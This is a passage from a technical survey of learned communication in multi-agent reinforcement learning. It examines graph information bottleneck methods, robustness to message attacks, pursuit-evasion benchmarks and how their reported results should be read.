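G2A did best with complete messages, but CGIBNet's performance fell far less when message traffic decreased. A second round of messages raised CGIBNet's reward to −1,073, but three or more rounds made training collapse. Tian and colleagues tried two ordinary StarCraft maps, where methods with and without messages did almost equally well. They concluded that the units on these maps could already see enough without messages.

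MAGI (2024) uses the graph bottleneck to protect messages against interference. Its authors, Ding, Du and colleagues, in *Learning Efficient and Robust Multi-Agent Communication via Graph Information Bottleneck*, reason that a message containing only what the receiver needs gives noise less to act on. MAGI aims to

minimise −I(Y;M) + β I(D;M)

where Y is the agents' chosen actions. Each agent samples a few neighbours to listen to, with attention weights as the probabilities. The link penalty compares these weights with a uniform distribution. Listening to only one of four neighbours costs 1.39 nats and listening equally to all four costs nothing, so the penalty spreads attention instead of cutting links. That could plausibly help under attack, since no single link matters as much.

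The researchers added Gaussian noise to the agents' features and altered the links. Removing links at random did little damage, so they used an attack that follows the gradient to find the most harmful changes. They also tried two other published attacks. These are the win rates on the StarCraft map MMM3, in per cent:

| Attack | TarMAC | MAGIC | MAGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in features, altered links | 45.4 | 56.1 | 71.3 |
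| IG-JSMA (features and links) | 39.2 | 49.1 | 67.3 |
| GUA (links only) | 42.4 | 51.8 | 65.1 |

Without the bottleneck, MAGI's win rate under attack fell from 82.9% to 60.1% on the map MMM2 and from 92.6% to 68.1% on 8m_vs_9m. This is good evidence that the bottleneck made this system more robust, but the test removed both penalties at once, so it doesn't show whether the penalty on links or the one on content mattered more. The absolute scores are less dependable. When Duan and colleagues later trained MAGI on MMM2 without an attack, it averaged only 52.8%, with a standard deviation of 35 points.

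Both methods judge a link by the features of the agents at both ends. This is a practical problem because some part of the system must receive pursuer 1's information before it can determine whether any of it is useful to pursuer 2.

### CDE-GIB: the sender decides

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Event-Triggered Integrated Communication and Control with Graph Information Bottleneck Optimization*, make this objection to MAGI, whose agents must contact everyone in range before judging what matters. In their own method, CDE-GIB, each agent decides by itself when to send:

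1. A network takes the agent's present observation and the one from the last time it sent a message.
2. The agent compares the network's output with its latest estimate of the whole team's state. The score is their cosine similarity, which is at most 1.
3. It sends a message to its neighbours if the score exceeds a threshold.
4. If it stays silent, its neighbours put zeros in place of the message.

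The threshold is cζᵗ, where t is the time step and ζ lies between 0 and 1, so the threshold falls during the episode. If it started at 0.9 and shrank by 2% per step, it would be 0.33 after 50 steps and 0.12 after 100. This makes sending easier later in the episode, when the agents' estimates have drifted further from the truth. During training, one loss pushes the scores towards zero, and the reward includes a small penalty for sending.

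The tests used seven simulated drones flying in formation. The trigger reduced the volume of communication by 2.6% to 8.5%, depending on the drones' range. At a range of 2.7 metres, the volume fell from 1,087 to 994 in the paper's units. This saving is small, given that the trigger requires an extra network and a threshold that needs tuning.

The bottleneck compresses the estimate of the team's state that each drone forms after receiving its messages, so it doesn't shorten what the drones transmit. It reduced the reported size of that estimate from 507 to 216 at the same range. As in MASIA, the target is everyone's observations, so the estimate can retain details that the task doesn't need.

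### HIBCG: cheap links inside a group

The methods so far apply the same rule to every link. HIBCG, whose authors also developed BVME, assumes that a team divides into groups whose members need to communicate mostly with one another. It builds on GACG, the sparse-graph method introduced in *Group-Aware Coordination Graph for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), and works in four steps:

1. GACG scores every pair of agents from their observations and samples an initial graph. Another network sorts the agents into groups according to their recent observations. The researcher chooses the number of groups, and a separate loss encourages agents to act like their own group and unlike the others.
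2. Before each round of message passing, a network assigns every possible link a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. HIBCG samples a strength for each link and closes the weak ones.
3. The agents pass vectors over the links that remain.
4. After the last round, each agent compresses what it has gathered into a noisy code, as in BVME. Its value network takes this code together with its own observation and previous action.

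The training loss is

L = TD loss + λ_g × (group loss) + λ_A × (link penalty) + λ_X × (content penalty)

Both penalties use the Gaussian KL formula from BVME. For links, the prior is centred on zero and its width σ₀ depends on the groups. By default, σ₀ is 0.1 for links inside a group and 0.01 for links between groups. A link with μ = 0.1 adds μ²/(2σ₀²) to the penalty:

- inside a group, 0.01/0.02 = 0.5 nats;
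- between groups, 0.01/0.0002 = 50 nats.

At the same strength, a link between groups incurs a hundred times the penalty of a link within a group, so HIBCG should keep it only if it greatly improves the value estimates. Multiplying the weight λ_A by a hundred for links between groups would have the same effect on the μ² term, so the idea doesn't depend on using different priors.

Duan and colleagues prove that the best group prior never gives a looser bound on the links' information than the best uniform prior, since a uniform prior is a group prior with equal widths. They call this a no-regret guarantee. It doesn't cover how well the team plays. It also doesn't apply to HIBCG as they ran it, because they set the widths by hand. In their worked example with ten agents, the links' variances are 0.9 and 0.8 inside the two groups and 0.3 between them. A uniform prior with variance 0.6 overstates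 the information by 6.2 nats, while a group prior that matches the variances exactly doesn't overstate it at all. A group prior with variances wrongly set to 0.3 inside the groups and 0.8 between them would overstate it by 28 nats.

The link penalty restricts the routes information can take, but it isn't needed to limit what the agents learn from one another. Messages reach the value network only through the final code, so the content penalty alone bounds all the information that gets through, including what the choice of links reveals.

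HIBCG would still require a lot of communication over a radio. In all the reported experiments, a central module builds the graph at every step from all the agents' observations, so every agent must first send its observation to that module. Duan and colleagues suggest freezing the graph after training to avoid this step, but the links could then no longer change in response to events, and the paper reports no results for that version.

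### Results with and without groups

Duan and colleagues trained each method at least five times. The groups' contribution is clearest in three of their tests. The first, MMM2, is a StarCraft battle with ten units of three types: marines, marauders and medivacs, which heal the others. The second, 25m, is a StarCraft battle with 25 identical marines. The third is an MAgent battle with 36 agents on each side. CommFormer is another method that learns its communication graph. The table gives win rates in per cent for the StarCraft maps and returns for MAgent, with standard deviations.

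| Method | MMM2 | 25m | MAgent, 36 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX, no graph or messages | 38.6 ± 25 | 98.1 ± 1 | 2.19 ± 0.37 |
| GACG, no bottleneck | 48.8 ± 33 | 96.0 ± 3 | 1.63 ± 1.79 |
| Content penalty only (BVME) | 75.5 ± 8 | 95.9 ± 2 | 1.43 ± 1.85 |
| Link penalty only | 50.2 ± 18 | 94.3 ± 4 | 1.87 ± 0.84 |
| Both, uniform prior | 54.2 ± 38 | 96.5 ± 2 | 1.72 ± 1.36 |
| Both, group prior (HIBCG) | 81.4 ± 6 | 97.2 ± 1 | 2.74 ± 0.43 |
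| CommFormer | 77.4 ± 8 | 98.3 ± 1 | 2.50 ± 0.13 |

On MMM2, the group prior raised the win rate from 54.2% to 81.4%. The uniform version's standard deviation of 38 points suggests that it learned well in some runs and hardly at all in others, so the groups seem mainly to have made training more reliable. Duan and colleagues report that the difference is statistically significant, but with five runs each, the difference is only about 1.6 standard errors. More runs would be needed to establish its size.

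They call the group prior the primary source of gains, but the content penalty alone raised GACG's win rate from 48.8% to 75.5%. Adding a uniform link penalty then lowered the rate by 21 points, and the group prior raised it by more than that. The complete method's win rate was 6 points higher than BVME's, a difference that could be due to chance.

Better evidence for the groups comes from reversing the prior, so that links between groups were penalized lightly and links inside them heavily. On MMM2 the win rate was then 51.1%, about the same as with the uniform prior, so it seems to matter which links are penalized lightly. However, HIBCG's prior is also wider on average than the uniform prior, which used a width of 0.01 everywhere, and Duan and colleagues didn't test a uniform width of 0.1.

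On 25m the groups brought no real gain, as expected when all units are alike. QMIX also won slightly more often than HIBCG there. The win rate on this map is already 98% without any messages, so a communication method can improve it only slightly.

### The row without a graph

In the 36-agent battle, QMIX, which uses no graph, scored 2.19, higher than GACG, either penalty alone, or both penalties with a uniform prior. Duan and colleagues write that each added component improves on the one before and that QMIX comes last, but this does not match their table. The order on MMM2 also differs from the one they give, since the content penalty alone beats both versions that include the link penalty with a uniform or no group prior.

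Failed training runs probably explain much of the gap. For the content penalty alone, four runs near 2.2 and one near −1.8 would give about the reported average and spread, and Duan and colleagues report that one run in five ended with a negative return. All five QMIX runs ended above zero. If this is right, a graph didn't make a typical team much worse, but it made training more likely to fail.

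The graph affects an agent's decisions only through the message code, so once HIBCG's messages had become empty on MAgent, the choice of links couldn't affect decisions either. HIBCG kept only 13% to 14% of the links in these battles and penalized links between groups about 900 times as heavily as those inside them, but neither fact can explain how the trained agents fought. HIBCG's lead over QMIX, 2.74 to 2.19, must come from some effect on training. The noise, the group loss and the additional network layers are all possible causes, and the ablation doesn't separate them.

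The lead is also sensitive to when one measures it. Duan and colleagues present it as growing with the size of the team, but they stopped the larger battles after 2 million steps and the smallest after 3 million. They also give results for all sizes at 3 million:

| Agents | HIBCG and QMIX at 2 million steps | HIBCG and QMIX at 3 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | not given | 2.74 and 2.19 |
| 64 | 1.38 and 0.43 | 1.05 and 0.87 |
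| 100 | 0.83 and −0.22 | 0.45 and 0.05 |

With equal training, HIBCG's lead is largest in the smallest battle. In the two larger battles, its return fell between 2 million and 3 million steps, while QMIX's rose.

### When groups help and when they hurt

The group assumption is a useful prior for the link penalty. With 36 agents there are 1,260 possible one-way links, and the team's reward is a weak signal for deciding which to keep. If the agents split into two groups of 18, only 612 of these links lie inside a group, and HIBCG initially favours those. This suits a pursuit in which two groups chase separate evaders in different parts of the map, because each pursuer needs frequent updates from its own group but only occasional ones from the other.

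The same assumption is harmful when the important information is in the other group. Suppose three scouts can see the evader and three catchers can't. The scouts act alike and so do the catchers, so HIBCG's group loss favors putting the scouts in one group and the catchers in another. The penalty on links from scouts to catchers is then a hundred times the penalty on links between two scouts who see the same thing, even though only the scout-to-catcher links carry the information the catchers need to know where to go. The prior makes training less likely to keep these links, though it still can if the gain in value is large enough.

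MMM2 has some of this structure, since medivacs must heal units of other types. When a rival method with fixed links did badly on this map, Duan and colleagues blamed its poor handling of interactions between medivacs and marauders. They attribute HIBCG's success there to groups that match the unit types, but such groups would discourage those same interactions. Perhaps medivacs can see which units to heal without a message. Duan and colleagues don't report which links between types were kept.

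The designer also supplies the number of groups, which Duan and colleagues set to the number of unit types. On MMM2, using two groups instead of three lowered the average from 81.4% to 65.9%, but the results with two groups varied so much that the true difference is uncertain. On 1c3s5z, another map with three unit types, the number of groups made no difference.

They also claim that HIBCG adapts when a team's composition changes between episodes. In SMACv2, where this happens, the penalty on links between groups was only 0.9 to 9.5 times the penalty on links within them, compared with 41 to 908 times elsewhere. But for SMACv2 they had also widened the prior between groups from 0.01 to 0.05, which cuts the built-in ratio from 100 to 4, so at least part of the difference comes from their choice of prior.

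The simpler uniform prior is usually safer when agents are identical. On 8m_vs_9m, where the team is eight identical marines, a warm-up phase for the group prior lowered the win rate by 3.2 points, while on the mixed-unit map 3s5z the warm-up raised the win rate by 1.3 points. Duan and colleagues interpret the loss as a sign that imposing groups harms a team without roles. They suggest checking how differently the groups behave after 100,000 training steps. They expect the uniform prior to do just as well if the difference between agents in different groups is less than about twice the difference between agents in the same group.

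## Results on pursuit and capture

Pursuit games are a common test of learned messages, but messages can help much more in some of these games than in others. A message helps only if it contains information that the receiver can't see and that changes what the receiver should do. How often this happens depends on how far the pursuers can see, how the evader moves, how many pursuers are needed for a capture, and what the agents are rewarded for.

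### Pursuit on a grid

In *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks* (2018), which introduced IC3Net, the target never moves and every pursuer has to reach it. *When to Communicate* (2026) uses the same game. In its larger setting, ten pursuers start at random places on a 20 × 20 grid and have 80 steps. The hard part is finding the target, because each pursuer sees only its own cell and those around it, at most 9 of the 400 at a time, but can walk between any two cells in at most 38 moves. A message of 8.6 bits can specify the target's cell.

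In the usual version of this game, each pursuer earns its own reward for being at the target, whether or not the others arrive, so the one that finds the target gains nothing by reporting it. It can still learn to report if training passes the receivers' errors back through the channel. In a cooperative variant, the reward grows with the number of pursuers that arrive. Having a channel doesn't guarantee success. In *HYGMA* (2025), CommNet and IC3Net coordinated much worse with ten pursuers on the large grid than with five on a 10 × 10 grid.

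In other grid games, catching a moving evader takes two pursuers. In *Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (DICG), eight pursuers chase eight evaders that follow partly random escape rules. Two pursuers next to an evader receive a reward of 10, and a pursuer that tries alone receives a penalty. With a penalty of 0.5, an attempt has a positive average reward if a partner joins in more than 4.8% of the time. With a penalty of 5, the threshold would be 33%. Partners seldom join early in training, so agents can learn to avoid evaders, and a typical failed team crowds into a corner. As the penalty increased, DICG's agents gave more attention to distant teammates.

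*Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a similar game on a 7 × 7 grid, but the pursuers can't see one another, so a pursuer can't see whether a partner is in position. Each pursuer sees evaders up to two cells away.

Agents need messages less in a more crowded game. Farama's *Pursuit* documents a widely available grid game with 8 pursuers and 30 randomly moving evaders on a 16 × 16 grid. Each pursuer sees a 7 × 7 area, which at the start contains nearly six evaders on average, so pursuers seldom need a teammate's help to find one. A pursuer earns 5 points for surrounding an evader and 0.01 for touching one.

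### Tag and drone pursuit

In the standard version of particle-world tag, three pursuers chase one faster evader around two obstacles for 25 steps. According to Farama's *Simple Tag*, each touch gives the pursuers 10 points and takes 10 from the evader, which also loses points for leaving the area. By default, every agent sees where all the others are, and the pursuers also see the evader's velocity, so a message can add little except a teammate's velocity or next move. Researchers can limit each agent's view to its nearest neighbours, but agents can hide only in a separate game, Simple World Comm, according to Farama's overview of the particle world.

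*Learning Individually Inferred Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2020) uses a harder chase. The pursuers have limited sight and can message only teammates they see. The three evaders are faster, and each runs directly away from the nearest pursuer. Fewer than three pursuers normally leave a gap an evader can escape through, but two trained with the paper's communication method could still catch one.

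Drone studies add obstacles, limits on turning and a third dimension. In *Less is More* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026), four drones chase one evader through a cluttered space about 311 metres wide. The drones see up to 60 metres and fly at up to 8 metres per second, while the evader reaches 9. They capture the evader when any one of them comes within 8 metres of it. In *A Spatiotemporal Graph Reasoning Approach for Pursuit-Evasion Game With Communication Limits* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026), buildings block the radio signals between drones that must encircle a faster target. A network predicts the missing data, and the researchers report more encirclements and faster captures than with earlier methods.

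| Game | Pursuer's view | Evader | Capture | Main reward | Use for messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC3Net's grid | adjacent cells or less | stands still | every pursuer reaches it | individual, for being at the target | sharing its position |
| Grid with hidden teammates | evaders within 2 cells | scripted, partly random | two pursuers beside it | 10 per capture | attacking together |
| Farama's grid | 7 × 7 cells | random | surrounding it | 5 per capture | small |
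| Standard tag | everything | faster, can learn | a touch | 10 per touch | sharing plans |
| Four-drone pursuit | 60 metres | slightly faster | one drone within 8 metres | approach and capture, minus collisions | sharing sightings |

Messages matter most in the first two games. In the other games, a team may do well without them, so a high score there doesn't show that its messages were useful.

### What the scores measure

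The capture rate is the share of episodes in which the pursuers catch the evader before time runs out. A capture at the last moment counts the same as a quick one.

Average time to capture depends on how researchers count failures. If they average only successful episodes, a team that catches only the easy evaders can look fast. If they average all episodes, a team that crashes often can look fast too. In the tests by Ying and colleagues, episodes lasted 125 steps on average with a hand-written controller and 684 with their own method. The controller's episodes were shorter because 87.5% of them ended in a crash, and it caught the evader in only 12.5%.

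The return combines everything the designer chose to reward. In tag, an episode normally continues after a touch. A team that stays in contact with one evader for 20 steps can therefore earn 200 points, while a team that touches each of three evaders once earns 30.

Researchers also count messages in different ways. A broadcast to nine teammates can count as one message sent or nine delivered, and neither count measures the message's length in bits. A capture rate of 80% with 100 messages per episode can't be compared with another study's 75% with 50 messages unless both studies use the same game and count messages the same way.

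### IMAC against five teams of evaders

Wang and colleagues tested IMAC, which maximises the return minus a penalty for information, in a version of tag with four pursuers, two faster evaders and two obstacles. Both sides used the same method and trained against each other for 100,000 episodes. Each method's pursuers then played 1,000 episodes against each method's evaders. The table gives the pursuers' average scores. Its last two rows are averages over the five teams of pursuers.

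| Pursuers | IMAC's evaders | TarMAC's | GACML's | SchedNet's | MADDPG's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMAC | 32.3 | 28.9 | 28.3 | 22.7 | 34.3 |
| TarMAC | 25.1 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 32.5 | 27.5 |
| GACML | 21.5 | 11.5 | 13.9 | 25.5 | 28.5 |
| SchedNet | 24.7 | 7.8 | 12.5 | 6.0 | 21.5 |
| MADDPG with messages | 28.6 | 19.3 | 26.9 | 22.2 | 16.9 |
| Pursuers' average | 26.5 | 18.2 | 20.7 | 21.8 | 25.7 |
| Evaders' own average | −9.0 | −22.5 | −19.8 | −33.7 | −23.9 |

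IMAC's pursuers had the best average score over all the evaders, 29.3 compared with 26.2 for TarMAC's. Wang and colleagues also write that IMAC's pursuers scored higher than all the others against the same evaders, but the table shows them third against SchedNet's evaders, behind TarMAC's and GACML's.

They also conclude that IMAC's evaders were stronger than most, because these evaders scored highest against four of the five teams of pursuers. But pursuers also scored highest, on average, against IMAC's evaders, which suggests the opposite. Both results are possible because the two sides are rewarded differently. Pursuers also earn points for getting close, and evaders lose points for leaving the area. An evader that stays inside the boundary with pursuers close behind it could therefore score well while the pursuers do too. The table doesn't include capture rates, which would have shown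 which evaders were harder to catch.

Every team sends messages, as in the navigation test, so the comparison can't measure what messages added. Every agent also observes the relative positions of the others, which leaves less for the messages to convey.

### Pursuit with a bandwidth limit

In a second test, Wang and colleagues applied the bandwidth limit from their navigation experiment, shrinking messages to a variance of 1 (the tighter limit) or 5. They trained one version of IMAC with a prior variance of 5 and another with 10. The columns below are teams of pursuers, and the rows are teams of evaders.

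| Evaders | MADDPG, limit 1 | IMAC-5, limit 1 | IMAC-10, limit 1 | MADDPG, limit 5 | IMAC-10, limit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG, limit 1 | 18.0 | 38.9 | 26.7 | 26.3 | 45.9 |
| MADDPG, limit 5 | 24.2 | 34.5 | 35.0 | 15.7 | 26.4 |
| IMAC, no limit | 22.4 | 10.0 | 9.7 | 29.1 | 11.5 |
| IMAC-5, limit 1 | 47.6 | 26.3 | 9.8 | 27.1 | 30.0 |
| IMAC-10, limit 1 | 34.3 | 11.8 | 9.8 | 23.4 | 29.1 |
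| IMAC-10, limit 5 | 50.8 | 38.3 | 37.5 | 32.2 | 22.3 |
| Average | 32.9 | 26.6 | 21.4 | 25.6 | 27.5 |

With the tighter bandwidth limit, MADDPG's pursuers scored higher than both versions of IMAC against four of the six teams of evaders. With the looser limit, IMAC scored higher against four of the six. Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that IMAC withstands limited bandwidth better.

Supporting that conclusion requires showing how much each method lost. IMAC's pursuers scored 44.6 against IMAC's evaders without a limit and about 10 with one. The table has no MADDPG pursuers without a limit, but in the earlier table they scored 28.6 against IMAC's evaders, compared with 22.4 and 29.1 under the two limits. By this rough comparison, MADDPG lost much less.

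The comparison is rough because the two tests gave different scores for the same matchup. With no bandwidth limit, IMAC's pursuers scored 32.3 against IMAC's evaders in the first test and 44.6 in the second, a difference larger than most of IMAC's leads in the first table. MADDPG's average was also higher with the tighter limit than with the looser one, which is hard to explain as an effect of bandwidth. Both results suggest that scores vary a lot from one trained team to another, but the tables don't include the spread between training runs.

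### Why learned opponents make scores hard to compare

A pursuer's score in these tests depends on both its own learned policy and the evader's. When a method trains its pursuers against its own evaders, a high score can mean good pursuers or poor evaders. If the method improves both sides equally, the score may not change.

Testing against other methods' evaders helps, but the ranking then depends on which evaders the researchers include. Suppose one team of pursuers scores 30 against evaders that run for the corners and 10 against evaders that dodge, while a second team scores 20 against both. With one evader team of each kind, both pursuer teams average 20. Adding another evader team that runs for the corners raises the first pursuer team's average to 23.3 and leaves the second's at 20. In IMAC's bandwidth test, four of the six evader teams are versions of IMAC, so the averages mostly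 measure performance against IMAC's style of escape.

Pursuers also learn habits that suit their training partners. TarMAC may have beaten IMAC against SchedNet's evaders because its pursuers' habits happened to work well against those evaders. Running 1,000 episodes between the same two trained teams can't rule this out, and only new training runs would show whether the result recurs.

An IMAC team could gain an advantage from better training or a better network as well as from its messages. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic with Hierarchical Graph Attention Network* (2019) describes a similar cross-comparison with three pursuers and one evader. Its method produced the evader that was hardest to catch, and that evader had no teammates to communicate with. The paper attributes this to how its network processes the positions of pursuers and obstacles.

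Researchers can compare capture rates directly by training each team of pursuers several times and running every team against the same evaders. They can use a scripted evader or, for more variety, a fixed pool of trained evaders that none of the pursuers has met.

### BVME with ten pursuers

Duan and colleagues tested BVME, which adds noise and a KL penalty to messages on a sparse graph, in a game of tag with ten pursuers and three evaders. They set the message width to 5% of the observation and trained each method five times, for 2 million steps. BVME had higher returns than GACG, DICG and the message-free QMIX. They report this result only as learning curves, without a final return or capture rate.

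If the observations follow the standard format, a pursuer in a game with two obstacles sees 38 numbers: 4 about itself, 4 about the obstacles, 24 for the positions of the other twelve agents, and 6 for the evaders' velocities. A width of 5% is then about two numbers, enough for one position on the plane.

The BVME comparison is better evidence than IMAC's in one respect, because it includes a team without messages, QMIX. But QMIX also lacks BVME's graph layers and noise, and either could affect training. Duan and colleagues describe tag as partially observable, but in the standard version every agent can observe everything, so how useful messages could be depends on how much the researchers restricted the pursuers' view.

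### Coordinating by watching

Pursuers that can see one another may not need a communication channel. Grupen, Lee and Selman (2020), in *Low-Bandwidth Communication Emerges Naturally in Multi-Agent Learning Systems*, tested this with pursuers that see the positions and headings of all agents. An agent that leaves one side of the playing field comes back on the other, and there are no obstacles to trap the evader against. A capture earns 50 points, every other step loses 0.1 points, and an episode lasts up to 500 steps.

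The evader follows a fixed rule. If pursuer i is at distance rᵢ in direction θᵢ, the evader picks the heading θ that minimises

Σ (1/rᵢ) cos(θ − θᵢ)

With one pursuer due east at distance 1 and another due north at distance 2, the evader flees slightly south of west, more directly away from the closer pursuer. If three pursuers surround it at equal distances and angles, the sum is zero for every heading, so no direction looks safer than another. Grupen and colleagues used this to write a "pincer" strategy in which the pursuers try to surround the evader evenly.

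The learned pursuers started out faster than the evader and were slowed during training to 60% of its speed. Both they and the pincer strategy worked well when the pursuers were faster. When the pursuers were slower, the learned ones caught the evader significantly more often than the pincer strategy did. A learned team whose members couldn't see each other also struggled as the pursuers slowed down.

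Grupen and colleagues interpret this as a simple form of communication, in which each pursuer adjusts to the movements of the others, much as wolves and dolphins do when hunting. In their recordings, pursuers make small shifts in response to teammates and sometimes move away from the evader to keep the formation intact. However, a pursuer that can't see its teammates misses any signals they send and also doesn't know which escape routes they already cover. The experiment therefore shows that seeing teammates helps, but not that the pursuers learned to signal through their movements. It is also a reason for caution about tag results, since agents with a full view can coordinate a great deal without messages.

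### Two bytes for a defender

When agents see less, very short messages can be enough. *Decentralization of Multiagent Policies by Learning What to Communicate* (Paulos, Chen and colleagues, 2019) studied defenders that move along the edge of a circle of radius 1 and try to stop intruders from getting inside. All agents move at the same speed. A defender stops an intruder by coming within 0.1 of it, and both then leave the game. Each defender knows its own position and the positions of the intruders it sees, but not where its teammates are.

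These agents learned by imitating an expert algorithm rather than from rewards. The expert saw the whole game and matched defenders to intruders, and a neural network learned from 10 million examples of the expert's choices for each combination of team sizes. Every defender broadcast a message of 8-bit values, and training shaped what these values meant.

| Defender's view of intruders | No messages | 8-bit values needed to come near the expert |
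|---|---|---|
| All directions | poor | 1 |
| Only the outward half | poor | 2 |

A defender that can see all the intruders lacks only its teammates' positions. A position on the circle is a single angle, and 8 bits divide the circle into 256 steps of about 0.025, much finer than the capture distance of 0.1. The trained defenders learned to send messages that depended only on their own positions, leaving out the intruders, which everyone could already see.

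With half the view, a defender might be the only one to see a particular intruder, and its messages depended on the intruders as well as on its own position. Two values, or 16 bits, can't describe several intruders precisely, so the network had to select what mattered for assigning defenders. Unlike reinforcement learners, it had an expert to show it the correct move in every example. The experiment shows that a short code for this task exists and that a network can learn it, but learning it from rewards alone may be much harder.

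The networks, trained on teams of up to nine defenders, still worked with fifteen, though less well. In one game of fifteen against fifteen, they missed three intruders, while the expert missed one.

### Drones that ignore their teammates

Ying and colleagues went further and removed all information about teammates. In the full version, each drone observes 83 numbers. The reduced version leaves out the 24 that describe nearby teammates and the 9 that describe roles and the shape of the encirclement, so 50 remain. Both versions use the same learning method and a path planner that gives each drone a direction around the obstacles.

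| Version | Captures | Collisions | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without teammate information | 75.3% ± 9.1 | 22.3% ± 6.6 | 684 |
| With teammate information | 72.1% ± 7.1 | 25.3% ± 8.9 | 655 |

The figures come from three training runs per version, with 500 test episodes each. The difference in captures is 3.2 percentage points, about half its standard error, so the experiment doesn't show that less information is better. It does suggest that the drones lost little by ignoring their teammates. In a separate test with evaders of different speeds, the reduced version caught 79.0% of the fastest, which flew at 10 metres per second. That is higher than its 75.3% in the main test, where the evader's top speed was 9 metres per second, so differences of a few points between tests are to be expected.

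The drones in the full version received their teammates' states directly as observations, not through a learned channel, so the study compares sharing hand-chosen information with sharing none. A learned message could have been more useful, for example if it reported an evader that only one drone could see.

The capture rule also favours independent drones, since one drone is enough to make a capture, but the team still needed an incentive to cooperate. The reward gave each drone credit for approaching the evader and reduced the capture bonus if fewer than half the drones were closing in. Without this credit scheme, the capture rate fell from 75.3% to 56.9%, a much larger change than removing teammate information caused.

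The version with teammate information deteriorated faster under delays. Ying and colleagues suggest that old information about teammates led the drones to make mistakes. This is a practical reason not to send messages over a slow radio link, although a drone could also learn to discount old messages if given their age.

### When communicating gives the pursuer away

In some pursuits, a message can help the opponent too. La Gatta, Mutzari and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Communication under Threat*, designed a game in which a single pursuer doesn't see the evader but can ask a control unit for its position. Each query also reveals the pursuer's position to the evader, which shoots. The probability of a hit is

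2 to the power −r/rₑ

where r is the distance between the two and rₑ is the shooting radius. At three times the shooting radius, a query has a 12.5% chance of ending the game. Ten queries at that distance leave the pursuer only a 26% chance of survival.

The researchers' method, SHADOW, learns separately how to move and when to ask. Between queries, another network predicts where the evader has gone and how uncertain that prediction is. La Gatta and colleagues compared SHADOW with fixed schedules over 500 test episodes:

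| Queries | Captures | Pursuer shot | Time ran out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.4% | – | 81.6% |
| Every 5 steps | 18.2% | 81.8% | 0% |
| Every 20 steps | 48.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Every 40 steps | 57.6% | 41.6% | 1.0% |
| Every 50 steps | 27.6% | 27.4% | 45.0% |
| SHADOW | 62.0% | 35.0% | 3.0% |

A pursuer that asked every 5 steps did no better than one that never asked. Asking moderately often worked best, and SHADOW learned to ask more often as its uncertainty grew. SHADOW's lead over the best fixed schedule is small, about 1.4 standard errors in a simple comparison of the two capture rates, which is weaker evidence than the paper's p-value of 0.013. The drop in capture rate between asking every 40 steps and every 50 also seems too large to come from the ten-step difference alone, so variation between trained policies may have affected the fixed schedules' results.

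La Gatta and colleagues also estimate the value of a query by dividing the pursuer's average payoff, when queries carry no extra fee, by its average number of queries. For example, a pursuer with a payoff of 100 and four queries would break even at a fee of 25 per query. This value rose from 31.5 to 52.1 when the pursuer, but not the evader, could predict its opponent's position, because with better predictions the pursuer needed fewer queries and won more often.

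The evader's strength also mattered here. The pursuer won 11.2% of episodes when neither side had a memory and 88.8% when only the pursuer had one.

This game has no teammates, and the content of the answer is fixed, so it tests only the decision to communicate. The same trade-off would apply to a team whose radio signals reveal its members' positions. A penalty per bit wouldn't represent this trade-off well, because the risk depends on the distance to the evader, not on message length.

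### A hand-designed rule for sending

Simpler rules are also an alternative to learned gates. *Robust Multi-Agent Pursuit with Preemptive Communication via Reachability-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Book and Bradley, 2026) presents a hand-designed rule for drones that must not collide with one another. Each pursuer already knows the exact state of its assigned evader and uses messages only to keep track of its teammates.

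After receiving a message, a pursuer assumes that its teammate continues at the same velocity. The teammate may have accelerated since then, so its true position lies within a sphere around the predicted one, with radius

½ × (maximum acceleration) × (time since the message)²

With a maximum acceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared, the sphere's radius is 0.75 metres after one second and 3 metres after two. A safety controller keeps the pursuer at least half a metre outside the sphere. Book and Bradley prove that this prevents collisions as long as the controller can always find a safe move. Finding one becomes harder as the sphere grows.

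The sender can calculate the same sphere to measure its teammate's uncertainty. It combines this uncertainty with a collision risk based on how close the two are and whether they are approaching each other. It sends its state when the combined score reaches 0.4 or after five seconds, whichever comes first. Two pursuers flying side by side reach the threshold after about 1.5 seconds if they are 4 metres apart, and after about 4 seconds if they are 20 metres apart.

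The table gives averages over 100 simulated pursuits, except for collisions, which are totals.

| Pursuers and evaders | Messages, every step | Messages, new rule | Capture time, every step | Capture time, new rule | Capture time, no messages | Collisions, no messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 8 | 8,536 | 260 | 15.2 s | 15.3 s | 15.3 s | 10 |
| 12 and 6 | 16,676 | 605 | 12.6 s | 12.8 s | 12.7 s | 80 |
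| 16 and 4 | 26,455 | 1,011 | 11.0 s | 11.0 s | 10.9 s | 100 |

The rule cut messages by 96.5% compared with sending at every step, ten times a second, without any collisions, and by 64% compared with sending once a second. Book and Bradley report a saving of 77.5% across the periodic schedules and a trigger based on changes in the sender's own state.

Capture times hardly changed, even without messages, because each pursuer chases its assigned evader without help. Messages in this task are useful only for preventing collisions, and even that benefit is uncertain. The team without messages also flew without the safety controller, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of messages from that of the controller.

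The rule is nevertheless a useful comparison for learned gates. CDE-GIB's learned trigger reduced communication among drones in formation by at most 8.5%, although the task and baseline were different. Book and Bradley's rule needs no training and bases each decision on what the receiver is missing. The rule works because its designers knew in advance that position and velocity mattered and how fast uncertainty about them could grow. A fairer comparison would test a learned protocol and a rule of this kind on the same pursuit task, with evaders that only some pursuers can see.

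## Testing whether messages help the team

A team may do better with a channel than without one for reasons other than its messages. A channel adds network weights, loss terms and often noise, and its designers may tune the new system for longer than the old one. For example, HIBCG beat the graph-free QMIX on MAgent even though HIBCG's messages were empty. The first test below gives the strongest evidence.

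### Training a team without the channel

The most direct test is to train a second team from scratch with the same learner but no messages. The two teams should match in every other respect, including how many settings the researchers try for each. Farooq and Iqbal enlarged a competing method to have the same number of weights as GVQ, but differences in loss terms and noise can also affect the results.

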